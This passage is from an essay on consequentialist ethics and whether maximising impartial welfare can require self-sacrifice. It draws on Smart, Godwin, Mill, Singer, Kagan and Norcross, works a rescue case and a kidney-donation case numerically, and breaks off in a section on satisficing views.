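# Morality as maximising a value, and when it asks you to sacrifice yourself

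## What it means to treat morality as maximising a value

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is compared with those of the alternatives. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed in Britain in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and in which the good that counts is happiness. Later philosophers kept the structure but included other goods, such as knowledge, friendship or the satisfaction of desires. A consequentialist's held value is whatever they think is worth having more of and use to rank outcomes.

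The value to be maximised is very often welfare, or includes it. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Your own welfare therefore counts in the ranking along with everyone else's, and the top-ranked outcome may not be the best one for you. Self-sacrifice means knowingly accepting a loss of your own welfare for the sake of something else. Whether morality can require it depends on details that the short definition of consequentialism leaves open.

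### A ranking and a rule

In the first half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart separated two judgements that a utilitarian makes. You judge which of the possible outcomes is best, and then you judge that you ought to do the act that leads to it. The step from the first to the second feels so natural that it is easy to overlook. Smart imagined an opponent like W. D. Ross, who thought that keeping promises is a duty in its own right. This opponent can agree that act A would have better consequences than act B and still insist that you ought to do B, because you promised to. He and the utilitarian rank the outcomes the same way but disagree about the rule for getting from that ranking to the act.

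In its standard form, the rule is that an act is right if no other act available to the agent has a better outcome. As Douglas Portmore explains in *Consequentialism*, this wording allows for ties. If two acts have equally good outcomes and no other act has a better one, either is permissible. The wording also allows the agent to choose between acts whose outcomes cannot be compared, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

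Smart took the available alternatives to be the things you would do if you chose to. Bringing a dead man back to life would be better than sending money to his family, but nobody can do it, so it is not an alternative. Doing nothing is always an alternative, so the outcome of standing on the bank while somebody drowns is compared with the outcomes of the other things you could do.

Maximising a value is a test of whether an act is right, and a person can accept this test without applying it before every act. When Smart's utilitarian sees someone drowning, he jumps in without wondering whether that person is a dangerous criminal, because he knows that rescuing people is almost always right and he has no time to deliberate.

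### Uncertain outcomes

If you knew exactly what each act would lead to, you could simply put the outcomes in order of preference. You rarely do know, and then an order is not enough. You also need to know how much better one outcome is than another, so that you can weigh it against how likely it is. The usual measure is expected value. Take each outcome that an act might have, multiply its value by its probability, and add the results:

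expected value = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + …

Suppose a coastguard can send a boat, which is certain to save three people, or a helicopter, which has a 40 per cent chance of saving ten and otherwise saves nobody. If each life saved counts as one, the boat has an expected value of 3 and the helicopter of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. The helicopter has the higher expected value, although the boat will probably save more people. Smart had this difference in mind when he said that the aim is to maximise the probable benefit, which is not the same as probably maximising the benefit.

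Consequentialists disagree about whether an act's rightness depends on its actual results or on the results the agent could reasonably expect. Smart's example is a man who pulls a stranger out of a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and finds that he has saved Hitler. Smart called an act "right" if it in fact produces the best results and "rational" if it is the most likely to do so on the evidence. By his usage, the rescuer acted wrongly, though from a good motive. David Cummiskey, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), considers a similar case in which a baby rescued from a pond grows up to be a tyrant. He finds it counterintuitive to call the rescue wrong, since that word implies blame. He reports that most consequentialists therefore judge an act by what the agent could foresee.

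Calculating an action's expected value requires a probability for each possible outcome. Smart admitted that nobody had a satisfactory way to assign objective probabilities to every imaginable event, and he considered this a gap in the foundations of utilitarianism. He added that ordinary prudence has the same gap.

### Promoting a value and honouring it

Philip Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, contrasts two ways of responding to a value. You promote a value when you act so that there is as much of it as possible in the world. You honour it (Pettit's earlier word; in this paper he prefers "instantiate") when you display it in your own conduct, even if the world then contains less of it.

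Suppose you can stop two other people from each telling a lie by telling one equally serious lie yourself. Someone who promotes truthfulness will lie, because one lie is fewer than two, while someone who honours it will tell the truth and accept the extra lying. Both may care about truthfulness equally.

Pettit uses pacifism to illustrate the difference between honouring a value and promoting it. A pacifist who honours non-violence refuses to fight whatever the consequences, while one who promotes it would fight in a war that really would end all wars. In practice the two may agree for a long time. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell all opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second.

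Consequentialists think we should promote value, which means bringing about as much of it as we can. So the number of people you could save matters a great deal to them when they ask whether you should give up your life. Someone who honours life by never killing anyone can do so without counting how many people would be saved.

### Agent-neutral and agent-relative

A value or reason is agent-neutral if it is the same for everyone, and agent-relative if it depends on who is acting. *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (Hammerton, 2017) traces the idea to Thomas Nagel and the terms to Derek Parfit, whose test is whether a rule gives everyone the same aim. The rule "do not kill innocent people" is agent-relative because it gives Alfred the aim that Alfred does not kill and Sita the aim that Sita does not. The rule "minimise the killing of innocent people" is agent-neutral because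 Alfred and Sita share one aim, and under it Sita may have to kill an innocent person if that is the only way to stop others from killing more. A maximising rule can also be agent-relative, as "maximise your own wellbeing" is.

David McNaughton and Piers Rawling proposed a more exact test, which restates a rule in the form "each person x must ensure that …". The rule is agent-relative if x has to appear again after "that", as in "x must ensure that x does not kill", and agent-neutral if it does not, as in "x must ensure that nobody kills". Hammerton builds on this account but objects that restating a rule this way can change it. An assassin who misses because his target happens to turn his head has not killed anyone, yet he hardly ensured that he would not.

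Pettit (2024), *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, uses this distinction to argue that honouring truthfulness is in effect promoting an agent-relative good, your own truthfulness. He reserves the name "consequentialism" for views with an agent-neutral value. Portmore and others also apply it to views on which each agent has their own ranking, and some philosophers argue that any plausible moral view can take this form. The choice of word matters little if the kind of ranking is clear. With an agent-neutral ranking, you must rank your own death exactly where a stranger looking on would, but with an agent-relative one you may rank it elsewhere.

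### Two ways of holding a value

You can hold a value because you believe it is the correct one for everybody, including people who don't care about it. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, defended the equal importance of everyone's good in this way. He began with a single person, whose good on the whole is made up of what is good at many moments. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that a moment matters neither more nor less merely because it comes later. Universal good is similarly made up of the goods of many individuals, and he thought it just as evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other.

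Sidgwick also held that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not merely at some part of it. He concluded that each of us has a moral duty to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or where we are less sure of knowing or achieving it. He thought the principle that nobody should put a smaller good of their own ahead of someone else's larger one was as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals, but he did not find "I ought to speak the truth" self-evident.

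The argument does not settle what the good is. Sidgwick acknowledged that it leads to utilitarianism only if we also accept that universal good is universal happiness, and that claim needs its own argument.

Smart wanted to keep Sidgwick's system without relying on self-evident truths. He assumed a non-cognitivist account of ethics, on which a person's ultimate moral principles express attitudes rather than report facts. He took the attitude behind utilitarianism to be generalised benevolence, the disposition to seek happiness, or good consequences of some sort, for all mankind or perhaps for all beings that can feel. He did not try to prove the principle. Instead, he thought a utilitarian could clear up confusions and then appeal to a feeling that the audience probably shares. Some people will remain unmoved, but Smart did not think this counted against the view.

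Generalised benevolence differs from altruism because the benevolent person counts himself neither more nor less than anyone else. Smart concluded that putting others first cannot be a principle for everyone, because if two men each insist that the other go through a door first, neither gets through.

Sidgwick and Smart disagree about the person who understands all this and still denies any duty to give up a smaller good of their own for a greater good of someone else's. Sidgwick would say that this person has missed a truth. On Smart's view there may be no such truth, and the two sides simply have different ultimate attitudes. A related disagreement is whether the value you hold could be mistaken. Pettit judges agents by what is in fact valuable, not by what they believe to be valuable, which makes sense only if there are facts about what is valuable.

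The reasoning from the value to the act stays the same, however. Attitudes, like beliefs, can be inconsistent with one another. For example, you cannot consistently disapprove of snakes and approve of all reptiles. Smart held that Sidgwick's deductions work in much the same way when the axioms express attitudes. So a person who really holds that everyone's welfare matters equally will reach the same conclusion about their own life on either account.

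Smart admitted, though, that benevolent people also care specially about themselves. If moral principles express attitudes, it is fair to ask why they shouldn't express this one too. He answered that selfish attitudes either fit with the general happiness or conflict with each other and largely cancel out, so nobody could base a shared discussion on them. This is a decent reason to keep them out of a public code, but it has less force for somebody alone on a riverbank, deciding whether to die.

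### The rescue case

Suppose some number of strangers will die unless you give your life to save them. Everyone who survives, whether you or the strangers, will live another 40 years, and each year is worth one unit of welfare to the person who lives it. Your choice has no other effects, such as a grieving family, people who lose your future help, or people inspired by your example. If you refuse, you get 40 units. If you give your life, each stranger gets 40 units, so the total is 40 for one stranger, 200 for five, and 40n for n strangers. Since the outcomes are certain, actual and expected value are the same.

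The maximising rule and these numbers do not yet settle what one should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of them logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. Four choices matter most in the rescue case.

Maximising a value requires deciding what the value is, because the rule itself doesn't specify one. As the Encyclopedia notes, a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas would qualify as consequentialist. If you valued only the number of goats in Texas, every option in the rescue case would tie, and if you cared only about preserving wilderness, the 40s would be just as irrelevant.

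If the value is welfare, we next have to decide whose welfare counts. Utilitarians usually include every sentient being. An egoist counts only their own welfare, and so compares 40 units with none.

You also need a way to combine amounts that belong to different people, which philosophers call aggregation. If you add them up, the five strangers stand to lose 200 units and you stand to lose 40. If you instead compare people one at a time, none of the strangers stands to lose more than you do.

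The remaining question is whether your own welfare counts the same as anyone else's. With equal weight, your remaining life comes to 40 units against the strangers' 200. Some philosophers would give your own welfare extra weight, often because of the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral theory is mistaken if it requires too much of the person acting. If each of your years counts as much as six of a stranger's, your remaining life comes to 240 units, more than the strangers' 200. If your years count for nothing, saving a single stranger is enough to outweigh them.

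## The impartial view: give your life whenever that saves more welfare

On the impartial view, you must bring about the greatest total welfare, counting your own the same as anyone else's. In the rescue case, you must add up the years of life on each side and do whatever leaves the larger total, even if that means dying.

William Godwin, an English novelist and the founder of philosophical anarchism, accepted this conclusion openly. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he imagined a fire in the palace of François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, in which you can save only Fénelon or his chambermaid. Godwin thought you should save Fénelon, who is about to write *Telemachus*, a novel that Godwin believed had cured thousands of readers of errors that made them unhappy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) recounts a version in which the chambermaid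 is your own mother, and you should still leave her. In later editions, Godwin replaced her with a valet, who might be your brother, father or benefactor.

Godwin then wrote that if he had been the valet, "I ought to have chosen to die", and that saving himself would have been a breach of justice. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *William Godwin* reprints the passage. He asks what magic in the pronoun "my" could overturn an impartial judgement. Preferring one person to another requires a reason that lies in the people themselves, and being me or my relative is not such a reason.

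Godwin ranked lives by more than welfare. He thought Fénelon's life was worth more than his servant's partly because Fénelon was useful to others and partly because he was capable of a more refined happiness. The impartial view doesn't need the second reason, which now seems snobbish. Godwin may not have been a utilitarian. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* reports Mark Philp's argument that he was closer to a perfectionist, someone who thinks the good is the development of human capacities, in Godwin's case the intellect. Either way, he thought your own life has no special place in the ranking.

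He did not expect the duty to die to come up often. He said he was bound to do "everything in my power" for the general good, but he was part of the whole, and he thought he could nearly always do more good in twenty years than in one. If an exception arose, he ought to be "content to die". He also warned anyone considering a voluntary death for any reason to beware of the false judgements that melancholy produces, and to remember how many people might still benefit from their life.

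### What a sacrifice is for

John Stuart Mill was more interested in what makes a sacrifice admirable. In "What Utilitarianism Is", the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he agreed that it is noble to be able to give up your own happiness, but he insisted that the sacrifice must serve some end. He doubted that heroes or martyrs would make it if they thought it would spare nobody else a similar loss. He thought that a person who gives up happiness for any purpose other than increasing the happiness in the world deserves no more admiration than an ascetic sitting on a pillar. He considered a sacrifice wasted if it neither increases total happiness nor tends to.

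By this standard, dying to save a single stranger in the rescue case is a waste, since you lose 40 units and the stranger gains 40. Most people would still admire you for it. Mill could partly explain this, because he distinguished a person's worth from the rightness of their actions, and someone willing to die for one stranger would presumably be willing to die for ten. But he would have to say that we admire the person's character and that the act itself achieved nothing.

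Mill wanted you to be "as strictly impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator" between your own happiness and other people's. Such a spectator has no stake in who survives and would prefer more survivors. Mill thought that people can serve others best by completely sacrificing their own happiness only in a badly arranged world, and that better laws and education would bring each person's interest closer to everyone's. Until then, he considered the readiness to make such a sacrifice the highest virtue a person can have.

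### Working the rescue case

The totals depend on how many strangers you would save. If we drop the assumption that nothing else is affected, they also depend on how many other people you would save later if you lived, each of whom would also gain 40 units.

| Strangers you can save now | Others you would save later if you lived | Total if you die | Total if you live | On the impartial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
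| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 | You may do either |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 40 | You must give your life |
| 2 | 1 | 80 | 80 | You may do either |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 120 | Giving your life would be wrong |

On the impartial view, you must give your life if doing so would save at least two strangers. That minimum rises by one for every person you would save later if you lived. Some philosophers reach the same verdict by asking what everyone involved would choose if none of them knew which person they would turn out to be.

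As the last row shows, a maximising consequentialist cannot treat a heroic death as optional. If you would do more good by living, dying is as wrong as refusing to die for two strangers when your survival would benefit no one else.

The good you would do later counts in favour of saving yourself, but the good the strangers would do counts too. Suppose that you and the two strangers would each go on to save one more person. Your survival is then worth 80 units and theirs is worth 160, so you must still die. Your later good deeds excuse you only if they would exceed what the strangers would do between them. A surgeon who gives away half her salary may have grounds to believe that hers would. The rest of us would have to guess, and we would have an obvious motive to guess in our own favour.

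Rescuers seldom face certain death, so the calculation also needs probabilities. Suppose an attempt has a probability q of saving k strangers and a probability p of killing you. If you stay where you are, you keep your 40 units. If you try, the expected value is

40 × k × q + 40 × (1 − p)

and this is greater than 40 whenever k × q is greater than p. In other words, you must try if the number of strangers you can expect to save is greater than your chance of dying.

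If you are sure to save one stranger, then k × q is 1, and you may refuse only if the attempt is certain to kill you. At a 99 per cent risk of death, trying has an expected value of 40.4 and staying put has a value of 40, so you must try.

Under the same formula, a rescue can be wrong. If a firefighter has a 50 per cent chance of dying in a burning building and a 30 per cent chance of bringing out the two people inside, he must go in, because he can expect to save 0.6 lives at a risk of 0.5. If his chance of reaching them drops to 20 per cent, he can expect to save only 0.4 lives, so he must stay out, even if he is willing to take the risk.

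### Giving a kidney

People who donate a kidney to a stranger accept a small risk of death to save that person. A healthy person can live with one kidney, and patients with kidney failure usually live much longer with a transplant than on dialysis.

Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor who had already given away most of his fortune of about $45 million, gave a kidney to a stranger in 2003. Peter Singer reported Kravinsky's reasoning in *What Should a Billionaire Give – and What Should You?* (2006). Kravinsky had read that about one donor in 4,000 dies from donating. He concluded that keeping his kidney from someone who would otherwise die meant valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's, a ratio he found obscene. In the formula above, k and q are both 1 and p is 1/4,000, so to justify refusing, you would have to give your own life more than 4,000 times the weight of the stranger's.

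The operation has since become safer. Massie and colleagues (2024), in *Thirty-Year Trends in Perioperative Mortality Risk for Living Kidney Donors*, studied American donors from 1993 to 2022. In the first ten years about three in 10,000 died within 90 days of the operation, and in the last ten fewer than one in 10,000 did. With this figure, Kravinsky's ratio would rise to more than 10,000.

The ratio is too high, though, because donors face risks other than death in surgery, and patients usually wouldn't die immediately without the kidney. Muzaale and colleagues (2014), in *Risk of End-Stage Renal Disease Following Live Kidney Donation*, estimated that 90 in 10,000 donors will develop kidney failure in their lifetime, compared with 14 in 10,000 similarly healthy people who keep both kidneys. Wolfe and colleagues projected in 1999 that Americans on the waiting list would live about ten more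 years without a transplant and about twenty with a kidney from a deceased donor. That estimate is old, and kidneys from living donors tend to last longer, so the gain is probably more than ten years.

For a donor with 40 years left, a one in 10,000 chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 0.004 years, or about a day and a half. The extra risk of kidney failure is 76 in 10,000. If each case shortened the donor's life by 20 years, which is a pessimistic assumption, that risk would reduce life expectancy by 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. Even counting a whole month of recovery from the operation as lost, the donor's total expected loss is just under three months, while the patient gains ten years.

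The ratio is therefore about 40 to one rather than thousands to one. The impartial view requires the donation by a wide margin at either ratio, but the correction matters to people who think they are permitted to give their own welfare extra weight. Someone who counts their own years 50 times as heavily as a stranger's could refuse at 40 to one but not at 4,000 to one.

In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Why I Am Not a Utilitarian*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that a consistent utilitarian would have to give his life so that his organs could save seven or eight people. Even if eight recipients gained only ten years each, they would gain 80 in total, and the donor would lose 40. In reality, no surgeon may kill a healthy volunteer for his organs, and patients who came to distrust hospitals would lose years of their own, so the totals would be different. But if we assume that nothing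 else is affected, as we do in the rescue case, Savulescu is right about what utilitarianism implies.

### What the drowning child can and cannot show

Few people believe that they must do any of this, so defenders of the impartial view often begin with a much easier case. The most famous comes from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer 1972), written in November 1971, when people in East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care. If you pass a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, you ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though you will dirty your clothes. Singer argued that giving to famine relief is the same in every way that matters, and that it makes no difference that the victims are far away or that other people could help and don't.

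Singer stated the underlying principle in a moderate and a strong version, which the University of Maryland's *Peter Singer* sets side by side. The moderate version requires you to prevent something bad if you can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The strong version, which he preferred, requires this unless you would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance.

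Your life is morally significant, so the moderate version never obliges you to give it up. Whether the strong version does depends on what "comparable" means. If one life is comparable to two, you may let two strangers die rather than sacrifice yourself. If a sacrifice is comparable only when it is at least as bad as what it prevents, you must die to save them. Singer favoured a fully maximising duty, which fits the stricter reading, but his pond example does not establish it.

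Suppose that, in the pond case, ruining your clothes and spoiling your morning would reduce your welfare as much as losing one day of life. The child stands to lose 40 years, or about 14,600 days, so you would have to wade in even if your own welfare counted 14,000 times as much as the child's. You would have a duty to die for two strangers only if your own welfare counted less than twice as much as theirs. Nearly everyone agrees that you should wade in, but that judgement is compatible with any weight from one to 14,000, so it gives us no reason to choose a weight of one.

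The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* says Singer recognised this limit. To support the maximising duty, he would need to start from much costlier rescues, in which you must lose both legs so that one child survives, or die so that two do. People disagree about those cases, so a defender who started there would be assuming what is in dispute.

The pond example might support the impartial view better if the rescue were repeated every day. If you must give up a day's welfare to save one child, it seems that you must do the same for another child tomorrow. After 40 years you would have given up everything without facing any single large demand. Singer's argument applies to charity in roughly this way, since there is always another person to save. The argument is serious, but an objector can answer that the sacrifices should be added together,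 and that someone who has already rescued a thousand children may stop. The first rescue doesn't settle whether the objector is right.

Critics of Singer have mostly attacked the comparison with charity on other grounds. The child in the pond is near and identifiable, and nobody else can help. Some philosophers think these features create a special duty of rescue, stronger than any general duty to do good. They point out that if you met a drowning child on the way to make an urgent donation that would save two lives, many people would think you should stop for the child. These objections don't justify refusing to sacrifice yourself in the rescue case, because the strangers there may be just as near and just as dependent on you. The only remaining difference is how much you would have to sacrifice, which is far more in the rescue case.

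### Too much to ask

The demandingness objection is that the impartial view requires far too much. On this view you must die if that would save two strangers, and you may not spend an evening watching television if you could do more good at a food bank. No act is supererogatory, meaning good but not required, because the best available act is always your duty. Defenders of ordinary morality think that dying for two strangers goes beyond duty, and that staying on the bank is not wrong.

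Mill replied to a similar-sounding complaint, that the utilitarian standard is too high for humanity. He said his critics had confused the rule for judging acts with the motive for doing them. A man who saves someone from drowning acts rightly even if he hopes to be paid, and he thought we rightly do ninety-nine percent of what we do from motives other than duty. Mill also thought that only about one person in a thousand has more than rare chances to do good on a large scale. The first reply does not answer the modern objection, which is about the size of the sacrifice and not the reason for making it. The second is less convincing now that anyone with a spare hundred dollars can pay for mosquito nets on another continent.

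It is also not enough to reply that people do more good by following gentler rules of thumb. That may be true of charity, but in the rescue case you can see that two lives are more than one. And an objector thinks that you really are permitted to refuse, not just that you are permitted to think so.

Bernard Williams gave an influential early version of the objection, combined with another one, in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against*. He described George, a chemist deeply opposed to chemical and biological weapons, who is offered a job at a laboratory that develops them. If George declines, the job will go to a rival who will pursue the work with more enthusiasm, so George can slow the weapons' development by accepting. A consequentialist must tell him to accept. Williams called this absurd, because it requires George to treat the convictions that make him who he is as one set of preferences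 among everybody's, and to drop them whenever that would produce a better outcome overall. In Williams's terms, George would lose his integrity.

The Encyclopedia's entry on moral demands separates the two objections. George thinks it would be wrong to take the job, not just that he may turn it down, so the objection his case raises is partly that consequentialists permit too much. A theory can also be too demanding without threatening anyone's identity, for instance by never letting you rest.

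Unlike George's case, the rescue case need not require you to go against anything you believe. A lifeboat volunteer who drowns while saving two people may be acting on the commitments that define her. Integrity would be at stake for someone who had to abandon the unfinished work his life is built around, or a child who needs him, because saving two strangers produces more welfare. But dying would also be a great deal to ask of someone with no special projects who simply wants to live. The objection that the sacrifice asks too much applies to both of them.

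This objection also applies to Ross, who was not a consequentialist. He held that you must produce as much good as you can unless a promise or a ban on harming forbids it. Neither applies in the rescue case, so his view requires you to die for the two strangers.

### Who pays if you may refuse

David Sobel thinks the demandingness objection looks convincing only because it leaves out most of what people stand to lose. *The Demandingness Objection*, a chapter in an online textbook on utilitarianism, quotes his example. Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. A critic of consequentialism thinks it asks too much of Joe by requiring him to give up a kidney. Sally could complain that a morality that lets Joe keep it asks far more of her, since she will lose her life. Why should Joe's smaller loss count against a moral theory when Sally's larger one does not?

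In the rescue case, you lose 40 units if you die, and the two strangers lose 80 between them if you refuse. If every loss counts equally, no morality could impose a smaller total loss than the impartial view, which always picks the outcome where that total is smallest. Philosophy, et cetera (2016), a philosophy blog, makes the same point about wealth, arguing that a supposedly moderate duty to help the poor imposes extremely large losses on the people who go without help.

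A critic who still calls the impartial view too demanding must say that your 40 units count in a way that the strangers' 80 do not, most naturally because the theory requires your loss and only permits theirs. But as Sobel (2007) argues in *The impotence of the demandingness objection*, anyone who draws that distinction has already rejected consequentialism. The objection therefore cannot be a reason to reject it, and the disagreement has to be settled on other grounds.

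A decent answer to this is that a demand is something a theory requires of the person it addresses. If you stay on the bank, nobody has required the strangers to do anything, so the word "demanding" does not apply to their loss, terrible as it is. This also explains why some people find it too demanding that you may not kill an innocent person to save your own life. If you obey, you are only letting yourself die, but the duty and the loss both fall on you. Ross's position shows that a person could accept a ban on killing one to save two and still object to having to die for two, so the demandingness objection is different from the complaint about permitting too much.

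Sobel seems right that the objection cannot persuade anyone who counts all losses alike, but this is less damaging than it sounds. People who feel that they may refuse to die for two strangers usually find that permission plausible in itself, perhaps more plausible than the principle that would take it away. They don't usually infer that a theory is false from the size of the sacrifice it demands. They do, however, lack an argument that would persuade Sally.

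### A failing in us, or a reason we have not found

Maybe we are too selfish to see our duty. Savulescu tries to live by a principle of easy rescues, helping others greatly when it takes little sacrifice, but says he would not give his life for five people on a railway track. He wonders whether this counts against utilitarianism or against him, and suggests that he may be "just not good enough" to be a utilitarian. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues more systematically that our intuitions about demandingness have unreliable causes and so should carry little weight.

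We have a stake in the answer, which is a reason to distrust our judgement. But most of us would not condemn a stranger for refusing to die for two people, although his death would cost us nothing. Self-interest could explain this only indirectly, if we excuse him because we want others to excuse us. Many people do think that a soldier in a just war may have to give up his life, and the textbook chapter argues that extreme poverty makes peacetime just as serious. So we do not reject every demand to give up a life, but we may still be right about the riverbank, because a soldier has a role that he may have accepted, and his comrades share the risk.

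Shelly Kagan wrote in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984) that almost everyone believes there is a limit to what morality can demand, and that most philosophers introduce the permission to do less than the best without defending it. He wanted to know what justifies this permission, beyond intuition. A good answer has to explain why you may refuse to die for the two strangers but must still save the child in the pond; otherwise it would excuse everything. It must also leave you free to die for the strangers, since defenders of ordinary morality admire people who do.

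Meeting all three conditions is hard. David Heyd proposed that reasons to pursue your own ends cannot be compared in strength with reasons to promote the general welfare. That would explain why you may either die or refuse. But if the two kinds of reason cannot be compared, your reason to keep your clothes dry cannot be weaker than the reason to save the child, so you may walk past the pond.

Thomas Nagel proposed that your own projects give you agent-relative reasons, and that these can outweigh agent-neutral ones. Since the two kinds can be compared, a trivial agent-relative reason is outweighed by the reason to save a drowning child. But if your reasons for living outweigh the reasons for saving the two strangers, it is hard to see how you could be permitted to die for them, since you would be acting against the weightier reasons.

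Heyd also appealed to justice. He argued that society may not sacrifice an innocent man for the general happiness, and that it is equally unacceptable to require anyone to work ceaselessly for others' welfare. Kagan replied that it can be wrong to impose a sacrifice on someone even if he is morally required to make it. Nobody may push you into the river to save the two strangers, but you might still be morally required to jump.

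Kagan's challenge assumes that the duty to promote the good is the starting point and that any limit on it needs a special justification. A critic can reject that assumption because the duty itself rests on something its defenders find compelling but cannot prove. Sidgwick took impartiality between people to be self-evident, and Smart based it on a feeling of benevolence. Someone who finds it equally compelling that they may go on living could ask why only their conviction needs a deeper foundation. Samuel Scheffler, who would permit each person to give their own interests extra weight, nevertheless tried to justify that permission.

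## Impartial views that ask for less

A consequentialist can try to make morality less demanding while still counting everyone's welfare equally. Ideally, the revised view would allow you to die to save two strangers without requiring it, but would still require you to save the child in the pond. Philosophers have tried revising consequentialism's account of how people should make decisions, what the ranking of outcomes is for, how much good one person owes, and whether to judge acts or rules by their results.

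### Gentler habits, same standard

On a two-level view, an act is still right only if no alternative has a better outcome, but people should make most decisions by simpler rules and habits. R. M. Hare developed the view in *Moral Thinking* (1981) and called the two levels critical and intuitive thinking. When you have time to reflect, you work out which habits would do the most good over your life, and the rest of the time you mostly follow them.

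The habits an impartial view recommends can be fairly gentle, because people have to be able to keep them up. Suppose one woman gives half her income to charity, wears herself out and stops after five years, while another gives a tenth for 40 years. The first has given two and a half years' income and the second has given four. Someone who plans to give away everything above a bare minimum also has little reason to take a better-paid job, since she would keep none of the extra money. Sidgwick argued that we know much more about what is good for ourselves and the people close to us than about what is good for strangers, so we often do more good by looking after ourselves and them.

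These are good reasons to avoid burning out, but they don't show that a tenth is enough. If the second woman could manage a quarter for 40 years, she would give ten years' income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral demands notes that the best habits may still require more than critics would accept, especially when few other people help and each contribution matters more.

In the rescue case, most of these reasons disappear. You know that two people will die, and you can't burn out from something you will do only once. At most, a strong habit of self-preservation might do more good over most people's lives than a readiness to die, and you might refuse out of that habit. In Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), a man named Juan pays for an extra trip to see his wife, although the money could have helped provide a well for a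 drought-stricken village. Railton allowed that the trip might be wrong and yet come from a character that Juan ought to have. Similarly, refusing to die could be wrong even if it comes from a habit you ought to have.

A defender can add that nobody should blame you for acting on good habits, but that only excuses the act, and the critics think it should be permitted.

David Brink combined the two-level view with a claim about welfare in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He held that people benefit from realising certain capacities, and that the size of the benefit doesn't depend only on how much they enjoy or want it. If so, giving up your projects may be a larger loss than it seems, and an impartial calculation would require it less often. Brad Hooker argued in *Brink, Kagan, Utilitarianism and Self-Sacrifice* (1991) that neither part of Brink's case makes act-utilitarianism,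 which judges each act by its own results, less demanding. He thought his argument against the two-level part worked equally well against Railton. The rescue case supports Hooker on the claim about welfare, because the strangers have capacities and projects too, and each of them would lose as much by dying as you would.

### Better and worse without "must"

Some people who call themselves utilitarians are puzzled when critics say that utilitarianism requires extreme self-sacrifice. They think the theory gives each act a value but doesn't command any act. In their view, it demands such sacrifice only if someone adds the claim that the best act is right and all the others are wrong.

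In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Alastair Norcross (2006) argues that acts are better or worse according to their results, and that there are no fundamental duties. He imagines a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village and could help at great risk to himself. Going would be best. Norcross would not say that the doctor must go, but nor would he say that the doctor is "completely unstained morally" if he stays at home.

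He argues that any line between right and wrong is arbitrary. Suppose that everyone ought to give at least a tenth of their income. Smith is wavering between giving 9 and 10 per cent, and Jones, who earns the same, is wavering between 11 and 12. The extra one per cent would do the same good from either of them, so a utilitarian should be just as keen to persuade Jones as Smith, even though only Smith would go from acting wrongly to acting rightly.

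On the scalar view, dying for two strangers is 40 units better than refusing, and dying for five is 160 units better. Refusing is the worse option in both cases, but it is not wrong.

A common objection is that a theory without requirements cannot guide action. To be useful in daily life, utilitarianism would have to say that you should do the best act, and then the extreme demands would return. Norcross replies that reasons can guide you without being orders. If cauliflower is better for you than pizza, you have a reason to choose it, and the reason is stronger the greater the difference. McElwee, who rejects the scalar view in *Right and Wrong* (2022), agrees with him on this point. Someone who can't afford the best hi-fi wants to know which is second best, and can find out from a full ranking.

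Suppose three strangers are in the water. You can save all three by dying, save one safely with a rope, or do nothing, and the totals are 120, 80 and 40. If you are not willing to die, the ranking gives you a reason to throw the rope. But a maximiser can give the same advice. Kagan (2025) points out in *Is Norcross Right about Right?* that someone who thinks every act but the best is wrong can still say that some wrong acts are much worse than others.

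Other critics think Norcross loses more than he admits. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, accepts that a scalar theory guides action to some extent but denies that we can give up "ought" without serious damage. Lang (2013), in *Should Utilitarianism Be Scalar?*, argues that utilitarians who believe in reasons for action cannot easily avoid judgements about duty.

McElwee's main complaint is about blame. He argues that when we say you must do something, part of what we mean is that you deserve blame for not doing it. Norcross had considered defining wrong acts as those for which punishment would do the most good. He rejected this because punishing Agnes as a scapegoat might do some good, even though she has always acted for the best and has done nothing wrong. McElwee replies that this argument is about acts of punishment, not about whether someone deserves blame.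 Outrage at the Nazis, for example, is warranted whether or not it achieves anything.

This objection seems right to me in the pond case, where it is not enough to say that leaving the child to drown is much worse than wading in.

The scalar view doesn't require you to die for two strangers, but only because it makes nothing a duty, not even saving the child. On this view, letting the child die may be far worse than saving them, but even that leaves out that you would deserve blame for it.

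Norcross later softened this view in *Morality by Degrees* (2020), where he allowed that an act can be wrong relative to a conversation if its results are worse than those of the alternative the speakers have in mind. Your refusal may count as right if they are comparing you with an ordinary bystander, but wrong if they are comparing you with a hero. Kagan objects that in some conversations this account is as demanding as the maximising rule.

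### Doing enough good

Satisficing consequentialists, such as Michael Slote in the 1980s, hold that an act is right if it does enough good. One way to define "enough" is as a share of the best attainable total, such as two thirds. On that definition, you must still die for the two strangers in the rescue case, because dying gives a total of 80 and living gives 40, which is only half.

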